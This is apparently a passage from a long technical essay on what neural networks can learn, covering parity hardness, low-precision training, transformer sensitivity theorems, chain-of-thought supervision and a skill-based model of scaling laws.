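Leaving the fine-precision regime matters only if ordinary training benefits from being in it. Abbe and colleagues doubt that modern deep learning behaves like their constructions. Their network has starting weights that encode an entire learning algorithm and an unusual activation function with five linear pieces. They add that even mild restrictions on the starting weights might greatly reduce what SGD can learn.

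An early experiment supports this view. In *Provable limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon (2018) trained a network to determine whether a 13-by-13 grid had an even number of black squares. Each of the 169 squares was black or white at random. The network had three hidden layers of 128 units and ordinary random starting weights. After up to 80 passes through 1,000 training images, it had learned those images but did no better than chance on new ones. It had enough data, since Gaussian elimination could recover the rule from slightly more than 169 images.

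Abbe and Sandon also prove that single-example SGD fails on parities if both the starting weights and the updates include enough random noise, provided that small changes in the weights don't change the network's behaviour abruptly. For small learning rates, the noise in each update can be much smaller than the update itself. But the limit on accuracy contains the fourth power of the network's size. With a million weights, a million steps, 100 input bits and constants of 1, it implies nothing unless the learning rate is below about 10^−14. Abbe and Sandon conjecture that random starting weights are enough to cause failure without added noise.

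If ordinary training never recovers single examples in this way, coarser gradients don't reduce its ability to learn parities. Its failures at fine precision would then need a different explanation, such as the very small gradients that Shoshani and Shamir found with Gaussian starting weights. This leaves a gap in the safety argument because the SQ theorem doesn't cover ordinary training at fine precision, even if failure seems likely. The gap is wider for fine-tuning, which starts from already trained weights. Those weights are neither random nor designed to run Gaussian elimination, so neither kind of result applies to them.

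### Loss in low-precision training

Experiments with 4-bit formats show how much average performance depends on small numerical differences. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format. The model's loss stayed close to that of an 8-bit version throughout training, and its accuracy was similar on most benchmarks. Switching to BF16 near the end, as the learning rate fell, narrowed the remaining gap, so some of the final improvement seems to depend on differences that the 4-bit format loses.

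*What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) compares several training recipes on a standard model with 8 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion, trained on up to a trillion tokens. It finds that some layers must stay in higher precision to recover accuracy at this scale. A run called 4-bit therefore uses more than one format, so no single value of ρ describes it.

The best recipe in that comparison also rounds gradients without bias, so that errors average out. Stochastic rounding, an older way to do this, rounds 0.3 up to 1 in 30 per cent of cases and down to 0 in the rest, so the average stays 0.3. Unbiased rounding is much less harmful than the worst-case rounding in the theorem.

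As a rough illustration, suppose a program independently rounds each example's gradient to a multiple of 1/16 and then averages 4 million of them exactly. The typical rounding error in the average is at most about 0.000016. This is a thirtieth of the sampling error, so training can still detect nearly all the weak average signals it could detect without rounding. But the rounding error is about 60 times the largest contribution of a single example, so it is too large for that example to be recovered from the batch by counting.

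Such a run could match the loss of a higher-precision run even if it had no access to single examples. The small loss gaps suggest that language models learn most of what they know from average signals, which SQ algorithms can also use. But the average loss can't show whether 4-bit training fails to learn a few rare skills that depend on finer differences.

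## Sequence length: functions that depend on every token

Transformers have difficulty with long inputs because each layer combines information by averaging over tokens. Theorists have used this to derive bounds that grow with the input length N, mainly for functions whose output can flip when a single token changes.

### Average sensitivity

The sensitivity of a function at an input is the number of single-bit changes to that input that flip the output. The function's average sensitivity is the mean of this number over all inputs of length N.

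With three bits, changing any bit flips the parity, so parity has a sensitivity of 3 at all eight inputs. A function that returns the first bit has a sensitivity of 1 everywhere. Majority returns 1 if more than half of the bits are 1. Its sensitivity is 0 at 000 and 111, and 2 at the other six inputs, for an average of 1.5. The gaps between the three functions' average sensitivities grow as inputs get longer.

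| Function | N = 3 | N = 100 | N = 10,000 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 3 | 100 | 10,000 | N |
| Majority | 1.5 | about 8 | about 80 | √N |
| First bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | constant |

Majority depends on all its input bits, but in most inputs the numbers of ones and zeros aren't close. At N = 100, 84 per cent of inputs give the same output whichever single bit is flipped.

A function's average sensitivity can't exceed its number of relevant bits, because changing an irrelevant bit never changes the output. The average can be far smaller, as the OR function shows. OR returns 1 if at least one bit is 1, and it depends on every bit because changing any bit of an all-zero input changes the output. But with 20 bits, only 21 of the million or so possible inputs have nonzero sensitivity, and the average is about 0.00004.

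### Why a sensitive transformer is fragile

For each token, an attention layer computes a weighted average over all N tokens in the sequence. If the network's parameters are fixed, no token's share of this average can be much more than 1/N once N is large. Changing one distant token then changes the output by an amount of order 1/N, which is too small to flip a parity.

Layer normalisation can make up for this. After each layer, it subtracts the mean from a token's list of numbers and divides by their standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.01, the division magnifies differences a hundredfold. Hahn and Rofin define the blowup of a transformer as, roughly, the product of the largest magnification in each layer. They prove that

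C × (average squared blowup) ≥ (average sensitivity)/√(N log N) − H/N,

where C is their constant that depends on the network's weights and width, and H is the number of attention heads (separate averages) per layer. For parity, the first term on the right is about 4.7 at 100 bits and 270 at a million, so long inputs require larger weights or more magnification. For majority and the first bit, it shrinks as N grows.

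A transformer that relies on strong magnification is fragile, for the following reasons:

1. Strong magnification requires a standard deviation close to zero, so a token's numbers must nearly all be equal just before the normalisation.
2. Suppose a small random change shifts all the network's weights. Among them are the biases that the network adds to these numbers.
3. A random shift in thousands of dimensions is very unlikely to leave the numbers nearly equal. The standard deviation rises and the magnification falls.
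4. By the inequality above, the network's average sensitivity then falls too.
5. Two functions with very different average sensitivities must disagree on many inputs, so the shifted network no longer computes parity.

Theorem 6 in the paper describes this effect in the limit, using sharpness, the average squared change in the output when the weights move a small distance in a random direction. N first goes to infinity with the network fixed, and then that distance shrinks to zero. If outputs are ±1 and the width is more than 12 times the depth, sharpness in this limit is at least the average sensitivity divided by N, minus a term that falls exponentially with width.

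For parity, average sensitivity divided by N is always 1, so on long enough inputs even a tiny shift causes a mean squared change of nearly 1. That is the error of a network that always outputs 0. For majority and the first bit, the ratio tends to zero, so the theorem sets no limit.

A transformer that computes parity sits in a very sharp minimum of the loss, where the error is low but rises steeply in almost every direction. Training can easily step over such a narrow region. Length generalisation, which means handling longer inputs than those in training, is even harder because a slightly inaccurate solution may work at the training length but fail on longer inputs.

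The inequality for finite N is of little use for finding the length at which this begins, because C contains the exponential of four times the width times a sum of attention-weight norms. Meta's LLaMA 7B, which Hahn and Rofin mention as a typical transformer, has a width of 4,096. If the norms summed to only 0.01, this factor would be about 10^71, and the inequality would hold at any realistic length even without unusual magnification.

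### Sharpness at measured lengths

Hahn and Rofin show the effect experimentally at much shorter lengths. They trained two-layer transformers of width 128 on parity, majority, the first bit and the mean of the bits, at lengths from 4 to 30. For each function and length, they trained ten networks on 10,000 batches of 1,024 random inputs. They then added noise of standard deviation 0.02 to the weights and measured how much the output changed.

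For parity, sharpness rose by about 0.05 with each additional bit and was close to the theoretical limit of 1 by about 30 bits. For majority, it rose by only 0.0018 per bit, and for the other two functions it hardly changed. In 39 successful parity runs at 25 bits, sharpness jumped just as the loss fell to zero.

These runs also show that training can reach a very sharp minimum. At 30 bits, ten million training inputs are only about 1 per cent of all possible inputs, so a network that computes parity accurately can't have memorised the answers. However, Hahn and Rofin discarded runs that didn't converge, so the sharpness figures don't indicate how often training succeeds. They found it infeasible to train a comparable network on parity at much greater lengths. With intermediate steps written out, which lowers the sensitivity of each prediction, sharpness stayed low even at about 300 bits.

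When several functions fit the training data, transformers tend towards the less sensitive ones. In another experiment, Hahn and Rofin generated random functions of ten bits, trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible inputs, and used them to label the rest. The completed functions had lower average sensitivity than the originals, and the less training data the transformers had, the lower it was. New transformers trained on all 1,024 inputs also reached flatter minima for the completed functions than for the originals.

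The theory has gaps besides its lack of a finite threshold. It describes the shape of the loss around a solution but doesn't determine whether training will reach that solution. It also covers only encoders, in which every token can attend to every other, while most language models are decoders, in which tokens attend only to earlier ones. Hahn and Rofin leave open whether decoders have the same limits.

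Other architectures don't seem to share this difficulty. Hahn and Rofin cite evidence that recurrent networks, which read one token after another, learn parity easily and compute it correctly on longer inputs. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (Wei, 2026) reports perfect length generalisation on parity for a network that repeatedly applies one local rule at every position until the result settles. The paper has a single author and covers small, exactly specified tasks. Its result still fits Hahn and Rofin's conjecture that the limit is specific to parallel computation with a fixed number of layers, because Wei's network, like recurrent networks, takes more steps on longer inputs.

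### Inputs that no single change affects

Average sensitivity treats returning the first bit as easy at any length. A newer theorem implies that it is eventually impossible. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, count the inputs at which a function's sensitivity is exactly zero, meaning that no single bit flip changes the output. They prove that almost every transformer of width D and depth L has at least

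N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5)

such inputs of length N, for all sufficiently large N. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have zero volume in the space of possible weights, so weights drawn at random from a bounded region belong to an exception with probability zero.

Parity and the first bit have no zero-sensitivity inputs. Once inputs are long enough, almost every transformer therefore makes at least one mistake on each of these functions, or gives an answer too close to the decision threshold to count. The same applies to parities of any fixed number of bits. Majority has exponentially many zero-sensitivity inputs, so the theorem doesn't exclude it, and Kövér and colleagues conjecture that transformers computing it occupy a positive volume.

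The proof shows where the exponent comes from:

1. Flipping one bit changes the final output by at most a constant times B × B′/N. B is the blowup on the original input and B′ the blowup on the changed one.
2. If each layer magnifies by at most about N^(ζ/(2L)), for some ζ below 1, each blowup is of order N^(ζ/2). The change in output is then of order N^(ζ−1), which tends to zero.
3. Stronger magnification requires a standard deviation below N^(−ζ/(2L)). The biases that produce this fill a region whose volume is proportional to the (D − 1)th power of that number, because D numbers are nearly equal only if they match in D − 1 independent directions.
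4. This volume is so small that the limit on magnification holds with high probability for many inputs at once. On those inputs, no single flip can change the answer.

The exponent rises with width, because a wider network has more directions in which its numbers must match, and falls with depth, because a deeper network has more layers in which magnification can occur.

Insensitive functions are rare among all possible functions, so their frequency does not explain why random transformers tend to be insensitive. Kövér and colleagues calculate that a completely random function of N bits has zero sensitivity at any given input with probability 2^−N. It therefore has one such input on average, and has none with a probability of about 37 per cent. Random transformers have far more. At length 100, with two to six layers and four ways of drawing the weights, the vast majority of inputs they sampled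 had a sensitivity of zero or close to it.

They also trained transformers on 10,000 examples of length 100. Every model trained on majority or the first bit learned it perfectly, but none trained on parity reached the correct pattern of sensitivities. The theorem's conclusion is the same for parity and the first bit, so it can't explain this difference.

A token's share of attention is proportional to the exponential of its score. To give the first of N tokens half of the attention, a network must score it ln(N − 1) higher than each of the others. This gap is about 4.6 at 100 tokens and 13.8 at a million, so tripling it from 4.6 lets the network handle sequences 10,000 times as long. Fixed weights can produce only a limited gap, so the network must still fail at some length. Raising the scores of a few tokens doesn't help with parity, which depends on every token.

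The parity result doesn't isolate the effect of sensitivity, either. Kövér and colleagues also tested parities of 5, 10, 20 and 50 of the 100 bits and saw much the same pattern as for the full parity. Even 5 bits can be chosen from 100 in 75 million ways, and detecting the gradient signal described earlier takes on the order of n^(k−1) examples, which is 100 million in this case, so training on 10,000 examples could fail for that reason alone.

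### The constant in layer normalisation

The theorem on zero-sensitivity inputs assumes that layer normalisation divides by the exact standard deviation. In practice, developers add a small positive constant ε to the variance before taking its square root, to prevent division by zero. This also limits the magnification in each layer to 1/√ε. Kövér and colleagues show that a transformer with fixed weights can then compute only constant functions on arbitrarily long inputs, which rules out even majority.

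Their trained models learned majority perfectly at length 100. This doesn't conflict with the bound, which is too large at that length to rule it out. Suppose ε is 10^−5. The proof then allows a factor of 1 + 1/√ε, or about 317, per layer. These factors are multiplied across layers, and the product enters the bound twice, once for the original input and once for the changed one. With two layers, the bound on the change in output is therefore about 10^10/N times another constant, where N is the input length. If that constant is 1, the bound drops below 1 only for inputs longer than ten billion tokens. With 96 layers, the required length is about 10^480 tokens.

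### A worked threshold for GPT-3

The zero-sensitivity theorem holds for "sufficiently large" input lengths, with no threshold given. There are only 2^N inputs of N bits, so the theorem's conclusion is false at any length N where the formula gives a number larger than 2^N. The threshold must be higher than any such length.

OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) has a published width of 12,288 and a depth of 96, so the exponent is 12,287/192 − 5, or about 59. At N = 100, the formula gives 10^118 zero-sensitivity inputs, but only about 10^30 inputs of that length exist. For N from 2 to about 535, N^59 exceeds 2^N, the number of possible inputs, so the theorem can't hold for GPT-3's shape at those lengths.

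| Model | Width | Depth | Exponent | Lowest possible threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 32 | 59 | 535 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7,168 | 61 | 54 | 479 |
| GPT-3 | 12,288 | 96 | 59 | 535 |

The exponent depends almost entirely on the ratio of width to depth. GPT-3 is three times as wide and three times as deep as LLaMA 7B, so the two have nearly the same exponent. Adding experts, as DeepSeek-AI did for V4-Pro, doesn't change the exponent. The formula doesn't include data or compute.

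The calculation simplifies real models in several ways:

- It treats an input as a string of two symbols. An ordinary token carries about 17 bits, so 535 bits would be roughly 31 tokens of text, although a language model doesn't read a token bit by bit.
- It assumes an encoder with standard attention. All three models are decoders, and V4-Pro also compresses its attention.
- It sets ε to zero.
- It assumes random weights, while the weights of all three models come from training.

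The figure of 535 is a minimum, and the proof works only for far longer inputs. To limit magnification, it has to show that standard deviations below N^(−ζ/(2L)) are rare. For 96 layers, this cut-off is still above 0.93 at a million positions. The proof's only source of randomness at that step is the layer's last set of biases. If these are uniform between −1 and 1, their standard deviation is about 0.58, so they can't guarantee a value above 0.93 when the rest of the layer contributes nothing. The cut-off falls below 0.58 only when N exceeds 3^96, or about 6×10^45. The effect may begin at much smaller N, but this proof can't establish that.

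Even above the threshold, the guaranteed failures could be extremely rare. At N = 1,000, the formula gives 10^177 zero-sensitivity inputs out of 10^301. A transformer meant to return the first bit could satisfy the theorem with an error rate of about 1 in 10^124. Kövér and colleagues suspect that the true number of these inputs grows exponentially, as their experiments suggest, but they have not proved it.

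Training also weakens the conclusion, because each set of weights has its own threshold and training can raise it well beyond the lengths that matter. The models that learned the first bit perfectly at length 100 are an example. Kövér and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold may exceed the input lengths found in real applications. They also argue that training inherits the bias of random weights, since a set with zero volume has zero probability under any Bayesian update from a random start. Training isn't exactly Bayesian, but a similar argument works whenever the final weights have a smooth random distribution over a bounded region. Under that condition, training almost never reaches a network that computes parity or the first bit at every length.

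### Context length and joint dependence

A longer context can raise N, but it doesn't change the number of tokens a behaviour jointly depends on. For instance, the last digit of a payment card number is a check digit computed from all the others, and changing any one of them changes it. In a 16-digit number, the check digit depends jointly on the other 15 digits, whether the number stands alone or appears in a document of a million tokens.

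A longer context has opposite effects in the two theorems. If a behaviour depends on the parity of 10 tokens and the rest of the context is irrelevant, its average sensitivity is 10 at every length. In Hahn and Rofin's theorem, average sensitivity divided by N falls from 0.0025 at 4,000 tokens to 0.00001 at a million, so lengthening the context weakens the bound. In Kövér and colleagues' theorem, only the total length matters, so adding irrelevant tokens eventually makes the behaviour impossible.

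The experiments at length 100 give more support to joint dependence as the measure of difficulty, since transformers learned the first bit despite 99 irrelevant bits. Irrelevant tokens can still enlarge the search for the relevant ones, as with parities, but this effect isn't specific to transformers.

A function can depend on many tokens without being sensitive. Whether a long review is favourable overall resembles majority, since most single words could change without affecting the answer. Whether a contract contains a penalty clause resembles OR. Tasks like parity, in which every token matters whatever the others are, include computing a checksum of a whole file and deciding whether a word occurs an even number of times. If a developer trains a model to do these in one step over increasingly long inputs, average sensitivity rises in proportion to context length, so going from 4,000 tokens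 to a million would raise it 250-fold.

One can estimate a behaviour's sensitivity by changing tokens one at a time and checking whether the correct answer changes. For a 200-token question, this takes 200 comparisons if each token has one alternative. The estimate can understate how many tokens matter. If a document gives the same date twice, changing only one mention may not change the answer, even though the answer depends on the date. The estimate also depends on which inputs one averages over. The theorems use uniformly random strings, and a function that is almost never sensitive on those could be highly sensitive on ordinary text, or the reverse. Hahn and Rofin suggest that transformers generalise well to the extent that real data has bounded sensitivity, which would make tasks like parity the exception.

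## Number of reasoning steps, with and without worked intermediate steps

The hardness bounds for parity assume that each training example consists of an input and a final answer, but language models also train on worked solutions. If a function takes k steps to compute, the computation needed to learn it from answers alone can grow exponentially in k. This exponential bound does not apply to intermediate-step supervision, which means training on the steps as well as the answer. With that supervision, the computation needed can be polynomial in k.

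### Parity as a chain of two-bit steps

The XOR of two bits is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, so it is the parity of those two bits. To compute the parity of k relevant bits, one can keep a running total and XOR one more of them into it at each step. If the relevant bits are 1, 0 and 1, the running totals are 1, 1 and 0, and the last of these is the parity.

A learner that sees only the answers has to find all k relevant bits together, among C(n, k) candidate subsets. If each example also shows the running totals, the learner can find them one at a time:

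1. The first total equals one of the n input bits. The learner compares it with each of them and keeps the one that always matches.
2. Each later total equals the previous total XORed with one more bit. There are again at most n candidates, and a wrong one matches in only about half the examples.
3. After k steps, the learner has tested at most k × n candidates.

| Input bits (n) | Relevant bits (k) | Candidates, answers only | Candidates, steps shown |
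|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 2.6×10^23 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 10^29 | 5,000 |
| 200 | 100 | 9×10^58 | 20,000 |

If half the bits are relevant and testing a candidate takes 1,000 operations, the crossover size is about 82 input bits with answers alone and about a trillion with intermediate steps shown.

### Training networks on the steps

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) prove in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* that neural networks can benefit in the same way. They study parities of half the input bits, computed by a tree of XORs that combines the relevant bits in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on. The training text lists these results after the input, and a recurrent network learns to predict each one from everything before it. Training uses teacher forcing, which means the network always sees the correct earlier results, even where its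 own would have been wrong.

With worked intermediate steps, the number of updates is polynomial in n. The theorem's bound grows exponentially with the number of earlier values each prediction depends on and with the degree of the polynomial that expresses it. Both numbers stay at 2 for any n when the steps are included, whereas predicting the answer directly depends on n/2 bits. Without the steps, the number of updates is exponential, though this result holds only for full gradient descent.

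After training, the network relies on its own earlier results, so errors can accumulate. Wies and colleagues show that the final error rate is at most the sum of the error rates at each step, so a hundred steps with an error rate of 0.1 per cent each give a final error rate of at most 10 per cent.

The paper extends the result to every function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time. A circuit with polynomially many logic gates can compute any such function, and the output of each gate can serve as an intermediate step. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn some of these functions from answers alone.

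In experiments, a transformer the size of Google's BERT-base language model easily learned the 32-bit task when trained with worked intermediate steps, but without them it had learned nothing after more than two million updates. The task has only 601 million candidate subsets, so training without the steps failed far below the crossover size for exhaustive search.

Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, show that a one-layer transformer can learn parity in a single gradient update, given teacher forcing and slightly more than n² examples. The transformer starts by attending equally to all positions. For each reasoning step, the gradient is larger for the two positions that the step combines than for any others, so one large update directs attention to those two. Kim and Suzuki fix the rest of the network to compute XOR, so the transformer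 only has to learn which positions to attend to.

The lower bound for training without worked intermediate steps is weak at realistic sizes. It grows exponentially only if the number of examples does too. With n^(11+ε) examples, training needs more than about n^(ε/4) gradient queries. If n = 64, ε = 1 and the constants are 1, the bound is about three queries on 5×10^21 examples.

The experiments are more informative. Kim and Suzuki trained transformers on 100,000 inputs of 64 bits, 32 of them relevant, in four ways:

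- **Answers only.** The transformer did no better than chance.
- **Steps shown, without teacher forcing.** The transformer built each step on its own earlier outputs. It got better at the steps, but its final answers stayed at chance.
- **Steps shown, with teacher forcing.** The transformer learned the parity.
- **Steps shown, with a consistency check instead of teacher forcing.** The check blocked later steps until the earlier ones carried information. The transformer learned the parity one level of the tree at a time.

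Labels for the intermediate steps were therefore not enough on their own. The final answer carries no information until every earlier level is correct, so training also has to stop early errors from spreading to later levels.

*From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) proves that roughly n examples are enough with worked intermediate steps, while 2^Ω(k) are necessary without them. The lower bound applies only to networks that have fewer than about nk/log n parameters and make a fixed number of passes through the data. For n = 1,000 and k = 100, that limit is about 14,000 parameters, so the bound does not cover any modern language model. The positive result is also asymptotic, since it covers k only up to n/(log n)^4, which is less than 1 at n = 1,000.

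The experiments show the gap at ordinary sizes. With 100 input bits, a one-layer transformer trained without intermediate steps exceeded its sample budget once k, the number of relevant bits, reached four. With intermediate steps, it learned parities of 20 to 100 bits, and the number of examples it needed grew roughly in proportion to k.

Repeating data narrowed the gap. Most transformers learned parities of 6 bits out of 20 from 10,000 examples without the intermediate steps, but they took up to 1,000 passes through the data, whereas five passes were enough with the steps. Without the steps, a four-layer transformer succeeded with 50,000 repeated examples and failed with a million. Paren similarly found that extra variety could slow training.

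### The globality barrier

Writing out the steps helps only if each step is easy to learn. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) measures how hard a step is to learn by its globality degree, the smallest number of input tokens that, together with a count of how often each token occurs, gives a non-negligible amount of information about the answer. "Non-negligible" means at least one over some polynomial in the input length.

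The parity of k bits, where k is at most half the input length, has globality degree k, because any k − 1 bits give no information about the parity. When the training text includes the running totals, the relevant degree is the largest for any single prediction, which is 2. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a transformer with random starting weights can efficiently learn to beat chance if and only if the globality degree stays constant as inputs grow. They call the implied limit the globality barrier.

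In one graph task, the input lists 2n links between 2n points, which form either one ring or two rings of equal size. The transformer has to determine whether two points are in the same ring. Any n − 1 links look the same in both cases, so the globality degree is at least n. A transformer with 10 million parameters failed for n = 7 and above, even after 100,000 updates, each on 512 new examples. For models with 25 million and 85 million parameters, the number of updates needed also grew rapidly with n. When the training text traced the path link by link, the globality degree fell to 3, and transformers learned the task easily.

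Proofs only partly support the conjecture. Abbe and colleagues prove that training fails on a variant with either one ring or three, assuming several technical conditions and gradients averaged over the full distribution. The barrier concerns models trained from scratch, so it doesn't apply directly to fine-tuning.

A model that learns the intermediate steps may still fail on problems that need more of them. On graphs of 24 points, a transformer trained on paths of 6 links reached perfect accuracy on those but failed on paths of 12. This failure disappeared with a format in which each step depends only on the question and the previous step. With the same kind of format, transformers trained on parities of up to 30 bits could handle 50 to 55 bits.

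### Easier examples in place of steps

A model can learn the steps without worked solutions if its training data includes easier versions of the task. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) studies a task that moves an item among N positions over k rounds. Each round applies a hidden rule, which the learner has to discover, and then a rule given in the input. Similarly, if a text gives only the date of a football game, a reader asked when the quarterback plays has to know that quarterbacks play football.

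A statistical query learner given only k-round examples needs either N^Ω(k) queries or a tolerance as small as N^−Ω(k). If training also includes tasks with 1, 2, 4, ..., k rounds, gradient descent can learn from about k⁴N⁶ examples. For N = 5, with constants of 1 and each unit counted as one operation, adding the shorter tasks raises the crossover size from 38 rounds to about 420,000.

Wang and colleagues use a transformer with log₂ k + 1 layers and fix some of its weights to suit the task. The first layer learns the hidden rules from one-round examples, and each later layer learns to join two results from the layer below. The layers learn in sequence even when easy and hard examples are mixed together, because a later layer gets almost no gradient until the layer below it produces something useful.

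A standard transformer, without the fixed weights, learned the four-round task from 100,000 examples with one, two and four rounds, but failed when trained only on four-round examples. The growth rates alone can't explain this result, because at N = 5 and k = 4, N^k is only 625, while k⁴N⁶ is 4 million.

For parity, easier inputs can serve the same purpose. Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023), in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, mix dense inputs with sparse ones, in which most bits have the same value. Sparse inputs give a partial signal about which bits are relevant. Suppose each bit is +1 with probability 0.95 and −1 otherwise. The average product of a 10-bit parity and a single bit is then 0.39 if the bit is relevant and 0.31 if it isn't. For uniformly random bits, both averages are zero.

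In some settings, a network with one hidden layer can provably learn parities of many bits if it trains on the sparse inputs first. Fully connected networks trained on the same mixture in random order, even larger ones, provably need more steps. The order of the data alone can therefore change the number of training steps needed, even when n and k stay the same.

### Reinforcement learning on rare demonstrations

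Worked solutions can help even when they are so rare that next-token training shows little visible benefit from them. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) train transformers to compute the parity of all the input bits. A fraction p of the training examples show the running totals, and the rest show only the answer. The transformer learns to produce both formats in the same proportions. Its answer is correct when it writes out the totals, but otherwise it guesses and is right half the time.

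If the transformer always outputs its most likely next token, however, a small p leaves it at chance:

1. A response starts with the first input bit if it shows the totals, and with the answer if it doesn't. A transformer that can't compute the parity in one step does best to output the first bit.
2. Given that start, the response continues with more totals with probability 2p/(1 + p), and otherwise stops.
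3. If p is below 1/3, stopping is more likely. The transformer outputs one bit and stops, so it is right only half the time.

With 50 input bits and p = 0.25, accuracy was still at chance after about ten million training examples. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 100 per cent with comparatively few more examples. Reinforcement learning makes correct responses more likely, and responses that show the totals are correct twice as often as guesses, so in a simple version their odds double each round. Their share passes one third after six rounds if it starts at 1 per cent, and after 19 rounds if it starts at one in a million.

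A model can therefore score at chance before reinforcement learning even though it has already learned the steps. Sampling many responses can reveal that it has learned them. At p = 0.25, about five of twenty responses would contain the full calculation.

The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of 1/p, but the model first has to learn from the rare demonstrations through next-token training. In the theorem of Tsilivis and colleagues, this takes a number of updates polynomial in 1/p, so the rarity of demonstrations becomes a size parameter. Scaling up helps because ten times as much data contains ten times as many demonstrations if their share p stays the same.

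Multiplication showed similar behaviour. For five-digit numbers with p = 0.25, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from near zero to about 100 per cent. For seven-digit numbers with p = 0.1, none of three runs had learned the worked examples after 38 GPU hours, so reinforcement learning had nothing to amplify.

Tsilivis and colleagues also fine-tuned Meta's pretrained Llama 3.2 3B on school mathematics problems, only 5 per cent of which included the reasoning. Reinforcement learning quickly raised its accuracy to that of a model fine-tuned on full solutions, and then higher. They suspect that the further gains came from knowledge the model acquired in pretraining.

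### The path-star task

Showing every part of an answer doesn't always help, because it can give the learner a shortcut. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) demonstrates this with a new graph-search task. Several paths of equal length lead outward from a central point. The input lists all their links in random order and gives the endpoint of one path. The model must write out that path, starting from the centre. An easy method is to follow the links back from the endpoint and reverse the result.

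The only difficult choice is the first point after the centre. With five paths, a guess is right one time in five. Every later point follows from the previous one by looking up a single link, and teacher forcing always supplies the correct previous point. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) explains that nearly all the supervision therefore trains this look-up. Only one token per example trains the search. To predict that token, the model has to trace the whole path back internally. This resembles the many-round task of Wang and colleagues without easier examples.

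According to *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), next-token training fails on this task even with plenty of data, but a transformer can learn it if a simple change makes it predict several tokens at once. The failure is an experimental finding, and *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* leaves open whether teacher forcing can ever succeed on this task in left-to-right models.

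The training objective matters too. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) compares several objectives on graphs with three or five paths of length three or five. On the largest graphs, only a model trained to predict the order of upcoming tokens reached perfect accuracy, while models trained to predict four future tokens fell short. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) instead inserts a later point on the path into the training text as a subgoal. It reports that larger models plan ahead better, so more parameters can help once the training signal rewards planning.

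Listing the path backwards would turn every prediction into a single look-up, with no search needed, even though the graph and the correct path would be the same. The difficulty of learning the task depends on whether each token is determined by only a few earlier ones in the order the training text presents them.

### When useful steps are missing

Some functions have no useful partial steps. One example is a function that assigns a random answer to each of the 2^k possible k-bit inputs. No rule connects the answers, so steps that lead to one don't help with the others, and the learner has to see every input with its answer. There are about a billion inputs at 30 bits, and at 89 bits there are about as many as there are operations in the reference budget.

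Other functions have useful steps that the training data doesn't show. Decryption is a sequence of simple operations, but only someone with the key can write out the intermediate results. Even for parity, the theorem of Wies and colleagues requires each example to have a number of step labels proportional to n. They leave open whether a fixed number would be enough.

Reinforcement learning can't always make up for missing demonstrations. Suppose a model has never seen a useful chain of steps. It picks 10 of 1,000 input bits at random, writes out their running totals, and gets a reward only for a correct final answer. Its chance of picking the right bits is 1 in 2.6×10^23, and the rewards don't guide the search, because a nearly correct choice earns no more than any other wrong one. In a related result, Abbe and colleagues prove that room to write intermediate tokens doesn't help on their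 three-ring task if the training signal depends only on the final answer.

These arguments assume that the model starts without any relevant skill, but a pretrained model may have learned the steps from another task. In *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025), for example, a one-layer transformer trained on an easier problem about strings can compute the parity of a whole string without further training, if a suitable procedure repeatedly feeds its predictions back to it. The procedure supplies the order of the steps, and the transformer has already learned to do each one.

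## Many skills of unequal difficulty in one training run

Each hardness bound so far concerns one function, and scaling up a run does not make that function smaller. But a frontier run trains a model on many skills, some common in the data and others rare, and a larger run contains more examples of every skill. If a model learns a skill once it has seen enough examples of it, scaling up the run lets it learn rarer and rarer skills.

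### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose a model in which total loss falls smoothly even though a network learns each skill abruptly. The name refers to knowledge that comes in discrete units and has nothing to do with low-precision number formats. The model makes three assumptions:

1. Predicting text requires many separate skills or pieces of knowledge, and at any moment a network either has a given skill or lacks it.
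2. Some skills reduce the loss more than others, and networks learn the most useful ones first.
3. Frequencies follow a power law. Skill number k helps on a share of examples proportional to 1/k^(α+1), where α is a constant.

Together these produce a power law in the total loss. For example, take α = 1, so that frequencies fall as 1/k². Suppose a network learns a skill after 1,000 examples of it, and each example whose skill the network lacks adds one unit of loss.

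1. Skill k appears in about 0.61/k² of the examples, where the factor 0.61 makes the shares add up to 1.
2. In a million examples, skill 24 appears just over 1,000 times and skill 25 just under, so the network learns 24 skills.
3. In four million examples, the same calculation gives 49 skills.
4. The share of examples that need a missing skill falls from 2.5 per cent to 1.2 per cent.

When α = 1, the loss falls as D^(−1/2), where D is the number of examples, so quadrupling the data halves the loss. In general, it falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). If every skill also takes up the same number of parameters, the size of the network limits how many skills it can hold, and the loss falls as N^(−α), where N is the number of parameters.

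### A test on 500 parities

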